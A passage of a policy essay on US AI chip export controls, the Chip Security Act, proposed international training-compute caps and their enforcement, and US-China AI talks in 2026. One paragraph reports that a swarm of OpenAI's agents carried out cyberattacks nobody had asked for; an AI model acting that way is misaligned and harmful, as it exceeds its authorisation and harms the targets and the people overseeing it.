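The Chip Security Act would add little to BIS's capacity. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would create work for ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people may be enough to write rules and process reports, but they could not inspect many data centres.

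### Objections to the bill

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law fears that the required mechanisms would give attackers new ways into American chips. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that was designed to give the US government access to users' communications and was included in only one commercial phone. Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

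In reply, the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes too far in saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The June amendment provides that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or anything that seriously weakens security, but it does not stop the Secretary from requiring them under other laws. Still, the Clipper comparison is a poor fit for delay-based checks, which reveal a chip's identity and rough distance and do not require access to its user's data. The risk is badly written software, which is a reason for outside testing before Commerce makes such checks compulsory.

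The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also doubts that location checks would work, because they are untested at scale. But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America in November 2026.

Lost sales are another worry. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass its defence bill without harming the AI chip industry. Foreign buyers may well distrust a chip that reports to an American server, and the Chinese government had already accused Nvidia of security flaws in the H20. The bill's sponsors argued in 2025 that better tracking could help exports, because Washington could allow larger shipments to partners if it knew where the chips were. No version of the bill guarantees larger shipments, though the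 June amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.

Other critics think the bill's requirements are too weak and would take effect too late. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, since an owner with advance warning can prepare. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and improved ones might not be until about 2030. Rehman also objects that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user but does not require it.

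BIS could act before these deadlines. CNAS argued in 2025 that the agency could already make location checks a condition of its export licences. An act of Congress would mainly force a reluctant administration to introduce them.

### The 2027 defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the Chip Security Act is through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations over the final text.

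Two other proposals would tighten the controls themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act concerns the machines and software used to make chips. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) stress the advantage the United States and its allies share in this technology, and the act's full name calls for "multilateral alignment" of their controls. Washington faced the same problem of aligning controls with the Netherlands and Japan in 2022.

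On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to further restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, calls his endorsement significant and says members of his committee want the measures in the defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill's final text in early December. Another Republican senator, Tom Cotton, was preparing to push for an investigation of Nvidia.

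## Whether the US controls lead to a global cap or take its place

The US controls and the bills in Congress leave American companies free to train a model of any size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would end that freedom. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could wipe out humanity. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until developers know how to do so safely.

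### What a cap would forbid

The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so one unmonitored group of that size could not practically break the ban.

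A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could legally train another model with that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals from 2025 that name a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP but require a licence for those of 10^25 or more.

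| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Approval or licence from (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 2,900 | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 290,000 | 8 years |

Miotti and Aguirre would also set two limits on computing speed, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. These are roughly the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Under the stricter limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years, which would give regulators time to notice it.

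### How much of the enforcement the US controls supply

An enforcer of any of these caps would have to track new chips, find hidden ones and monitor known ones. The US controls help most with tracking new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today if the enforcer follows each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, denies transfers anywhere else by default, and halts production at any plant whose output it cannot track.

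BIS has applied a presumption of denial to AI chip exports to China since 2022, though it now makes an exception for the H200. It does not track chips after export, though the Chip Security Act would begin to change that. It cannot halt production at a Chinese plant and can only try to deprive the plant of foreign tools. Under a cap, both Chinese and American plants that make AI chips would have to accept tracking or close.

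Finding hidden chips is harder, and export licences help little because they leave no record of the chips that American companies buy for use at home. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. But its search for the buildings that house the chips was limited to large sites and accounted for only 15 per cent of the total.

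Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and smaller ones much less reliably. This figure comes from a single open study, which found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it.

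As the last column of the table shows, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need eight years to exceed one of 10^27. The higher cap is therefore much easier to enforce, but it leaves less room for error about which models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues would try to enforce the lower one by combining sales records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

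The US controls do almost nothing to help monitor known chips. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and could switch off any whose use they could not verify. US law gives nobody this access to an American data centre. The treaty would also have to let the United States and China check each other's enforcement, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

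### The case that the controls are a first step

A treaty would need its own export controls. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips and chipmaking supplies to countries that refuse to join, and restricting their access to cloud computing. The United States already has laws for this, experience using them, and partners at the main chokepoints in the supply chain. If BIS built a register of exported chips and a network of servers to verify their location, treaty inspectors could use both, provided Washington extended them to chips in the United States.

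The controls might also give China a reason to negotiate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, so that Beijing prefers a deal that slows both countries. The United States could then give up the controls in exchange for such a deal.

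How much the threat is worth depends on how badly China needs American computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two US policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent computing from large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and stops licensing the H200. Rhodium, a research firm, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use in 2030:

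| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, deal-making | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

US policy matters a great deal if Chinese factories struggle, but much less if they succeed. In 2027, before new Chinese factories could make much difference, strict enforcement would widen the gap from 6 times to 12 times. An American negotiator would therefore have strong leverage in the next year or two but could not count on keeping it.

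This kind of threat works only if China believes that the United States will carry it out if there is no deal and withdraw it if there is one. The record since April 2025 supports neither belief. Washington has tightened, loosened and then tightened again its limits on China's access to chips, and none of these changes depended on anything China did about AI safety.

Supporters of the controls also argue that they would let the United States slow AI development without a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A larger gap in computing power should lengthen that delay. As Rhodium Group summarises the argument, the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. But the United States would then be choosing its own pace and imposing one on China, which is much closer to a substitute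 for a global cap than a step towards one.

### The case that the controls stand in the way

Most people who defend the controls want to preserve an American lead. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, write that "Export controls exist to protect America's strategic advantages". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the controls with defending a "substantial lead in compute" and says that democracies must lead in AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would give up the US technological lead. A government whose policy is meant to preserve that lead will not easily accept a treaty that ends it, and the better the controls work, the larger the lead it would have to give up.

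China has its own reasons to distrust the arrangement. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A rule that denies Chinese companies chips that American companies can buy freely is not reciprocal. A cap would be fairer, and the draft treaty would make the United States and China equal founding members of its executive council. But the United States would still have several times as many chips for running existing models.

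Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its export controls anyway. Washington tightened the controls two months later.

The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capabilities because they deepen the dependence behind those incentives. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. This is also a problem for a cap, because if Chinese factories could supply China's developers, a treaty could no longer rely on today's chokepoints to track new chips.

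But loosening the controls has not slowed that drive. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tries to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". Huawei's output gives some support to his view that China is behind. The head of BIS thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, about 1 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Beijing seems committed to self-reliance whatever Washington sells, so the objection counts less against the controls than their critics suggest. But that commitment does mean that a cap relying on the present supply chain would be easier to start soon than in ten years.

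A more avoidable problem is that the United States has been selling chips it could have offered in return for limits on training. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), Trump first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its revenue from certain chips sold to China, then settled for 15. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the later H200 arrangement a "pay-to-play scheme".

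Commercial interests may have affected enforcement too. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

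### Better algorithms weaken both policies

Developers now need less compute for a given result. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were more capable than every earlier model. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have affected those models. Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

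Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 10^26 FLOP, or about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Satellites could probably find a site of that size. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, 2,900 H100s would be enough, and a site that small could easily escape detection. Governments could lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail at that scale. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on AI algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Export controls on chips do not help enforce such a ban.

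Better algorithms weaken export controls less than they weaken a cap if the controls are meant to preserve a lead. American developers can use the better algorithms too, so a sixfold lead in computing power remains sixfold. If the controls are meant to stop Chinese developers from reaching a particular capability, they have the same weakness as a cap. After a tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, Chinese companies could use the 758 H100s they can rent at one site without a licence to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP in 13 months. With today's algorithms, this would take over ten years.

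### The calls to slow down, and the US–China talks

In September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that development should slow because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while ahead of its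 competitors.

Amodei did not propose a compute cap. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and could preserve the US lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. It described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and urged coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

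Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited that summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Xinhua's list of eight outcomes from the September visit contains no limit on training and does not mention chip controls.

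Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on rented computing took effect. Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). These commitments concern how governments use AI, so a country could keep them while training models of any size.

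Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides could make progress on farm trade more easily than on AI or chip controls. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, but that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027.
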